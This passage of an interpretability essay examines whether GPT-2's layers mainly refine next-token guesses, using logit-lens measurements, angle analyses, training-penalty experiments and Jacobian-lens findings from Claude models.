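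They first looked at the 1,579 cases before the last block in which an MLP moved GPT-2's eventual choice to the top of the list, where it then stayed. On average, the strongest of the ten units added 8.5 to the token's score, and the mean over the ten was 1.3. For tokens that lost the top place, the mean was only 0.1, and the strongest push up, 4.0, was about as large as the strongest push down, 3.6. Tokens seem to lose the top place mainly because others overtake them.

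This is what we would expect if GPT-2 were refining a prediction. But the measurements cover only the units' effect on one candidate at a time, and they don't show how much of each update relates to the leading candidates.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured that share directly, though not on OpenAI's weights. Oskin trained new models of nearly the same design as GPT-2 Small on an open reconstruction of its training text. Oskin passed each update through the final norm and the unembedding to get 50,257 scores, then computed the angle between these scores and the model's final logits. An angle of 0° means the update points straight at the final answer, and 90° means it is unrelated to it.

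The attention updates were between 75° and 96° from the final logits at every depth. The MLP updates stayed at about 85° through most of the network, then the angle fell to about 55° over the last four blocks. At 85°, less than 1% of the decoded update's squared length lies along the final logits, and at 55° about a third does. Belrose and colleagues had found similarly small alignments in Pythia.

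When Oskin divided the final answer's logit among the updates, the last few MLPs supplied almost all of it, and the last one supplied about a third. Under the logit lens, the final top guess moved into first place and stayed there at layer 9.2 of 12 on average. At 39% of positions, it did so only at the last layer.

The measurements don't support Oskin's description of the earlier updates as lying in directions that the unembedding throws away. They compare each update only with the final logits, and an update at right angles to those can still raise the scores of many other tokens, such as "Yamato" when the final guess is "Tokyo". Oskin's own analysis finds that each update promotes tokens of its own, and that these largely cancel at the end. The angles show that most of what the earlier blocks write doesn't go towards the final guess, but it may still be expressed in terms of the vocabulary.

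#### Why attention shouldn't carry guesses

Nostalgebraist describes GPT-2 as refining guesses in light of other guesses. One reason to doubt that this happens between positions is that the guess at position 6 is about the token at position 7, which is already in the text by position 20. An old guess is therefore of little use to a later position, except as indirect evidence of what the text is about.

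Oskin's causal test supports the doubt. Oskin took the vectors that each attention head averages and rotated them by 10° towards the directions that the unembedding reads. This raised the loss 64 times as much as random rotations of the same size did, averaged over five models. At 40° the ratio falls to 16, because even a random rotation of that size damages the model. When each position kept its own vector, rotated by 10° but not averaged, the ratio was only 1.05, so the harm came from mixing predictions across positions.

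#### Forcing a model to think in predictions

If such a model already worked mostly with next-token guesses, requiring every layer to contain a good guess should do it little harm. Oskin tried this by adding a second penalty during training, the KL divergence from the final output to each layer's lens reading, averaged over layers. In 2020, nostalgebraist charted the same quantity. A second version instead penalised the angle between each layer's decoded scores and the final logits.

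The table gives two quality scores for the models that trained successfully. Higher is better for LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, and lower is better for perplexity.

| Training | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.266 | 19.2 |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 0.191 | 22.0 |
| Penalty on angle | 0.258 | 19.5 |

The KL penalty clearly hurt Oskin's models, and stronger penalties hurt them more. At the strongest setting, LAMBADA accuracy was 0.142 and perplexity was 28. Models trained with the angle penalty did nearly as well as ordinary ones, even though their middle layers pointed almost straight at the final answer.

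In these models, however, the MLPs together added about 9,100 to the logit of the final answer, and the attention layers subtracted about 8,100. In ordinary models the MLPs added 255 in total. The logit lens would show a good guess at every layer of such a model even though most of what the MLPs and attention layers write cancels out, so readable states are poor evidence about how a model computes.

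Oskin's results come from a recent preprint, and training was fragile. Only five of nine ordinary runs produced a usable model, as did only six of the fifteen with the angle penalty. The models also have no bias terms and can handle twice as many tokens as GPT-2. OpenAI's weights may behave differently, but the slow early progress that Lad and colleagues measured in GPT-2 supports the same conclusion. The idea that GPT-2 mostly refines guesses therefore fits roughly its second half, but it describes the first half poorly, where blocks seem mainly to gather and combine information about the text.

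### What GPT-2 holds in other forms

Some of what GPT-2 computes is clearly important but clearly not a prediction of the next token. Examples include the information an induction head uses to find where to copy from, and the signal that "John" is a repeat, which GPT-2 Small uses to avoid that name in the Mary and John task.

Other parts decode to words that are misleading if read as guesses. In each of the last six blocks of GPT-2 Medium, *VISIT* found at least one MLP unit that was among the 100 most active more than 85% of the time, whatever the prompt. In each block, at least one of these units decoded to function words, which were never correct answers in the test. The units have unusually long output vectors but spread probability widely over the vocabulary, so they probably change the prediction very little. *VISIT* suggests that they add something like a constant to the stream. It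 also connects them to a few dimensions with extreme values, and earlier studies had found that models do much worse without those dimensions.

Geva and colleagues found another such group in the upper blocks. Its units promote rare tokens that are unlikely to come next, and they tend to be active when the next token is easy to predict. They seem to leave the top candidates of the existing prediction unchanged. Someone who decoded one of these units would see odd words and might conclude that GPT-2 was considering those words.

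The strongest version of the claim, that GPT-2 holds everything important as predictions, is therefore false. The marks and repeat signals are not predictions, but they determine which word GPT-2 produces.

### Evidence from much larger models

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a Jacobian lens to find another kind of content in the middle layers of Claude models, words that were neither the input nor the next token. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the middle layers decoded to "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

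The decoded words can also be unrelated to the text the model is writing. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through "crookedly", the middle layers decoded to "orange", and only the last few layers decoded to "edly", the next piece of the word. *Do Llamas Work in English?* had reported a related finding, that Llama-2's middle layers decode to English words while the model processes text in other languages.

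The Jacobian lens is built to find words the model might say at any later point, so it was bound to show some words other than the next one. But the researchers say the plain logit lens captured much of the same structure, though less reliably in early layers. The exchanges also show that the model uses these words.

These findings are evidence against the idea that most computation refines next-token guesses, at least in these models. Other experiments in the same paper show that the words the Jacobian lens finds account for at most 10% of the variance of the states at any layer, which leaves most of the variance outside any word-like form.

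A small share of the variance can still matter, so the researchers tested which tasks depend on it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the word direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The language information it uses for ordinary writing must therefore be stored somewhere the swap didn't change.

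The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position over a band of layers, sparing any word that was among the ten most likely next tokens. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while the prediction of ordinary text suffered much less. This suggests that ordinary text prediction rarely needs words other than the likely next tokens. It doesn't show that the model can predict text without holding predictions, because those tokens were spared.

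We can't assume these results hold for GPT-2 without new tests. The researchers leave open whether smaller models have the same structure, and their lens performed poorly in an informal test on GPT-2 in September 2026. To answer the spider question, a model must work out one fact in order to reach another, which small models may seldom do.

The researchers' explanation of why such words appear is still close to nostalgebraist's intuition. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient to store intermediate results in a form that already matches the vocabulary and that later parts can use with little translation. On this account, the middle layers hold words the model could output at some point, not only the next token. The concept units and "Yamato" in GPT-2 fit this description better than they fit "predictive space", but neither study tested whether GPT-2's later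 blocks use them the way Claude uses "spider".
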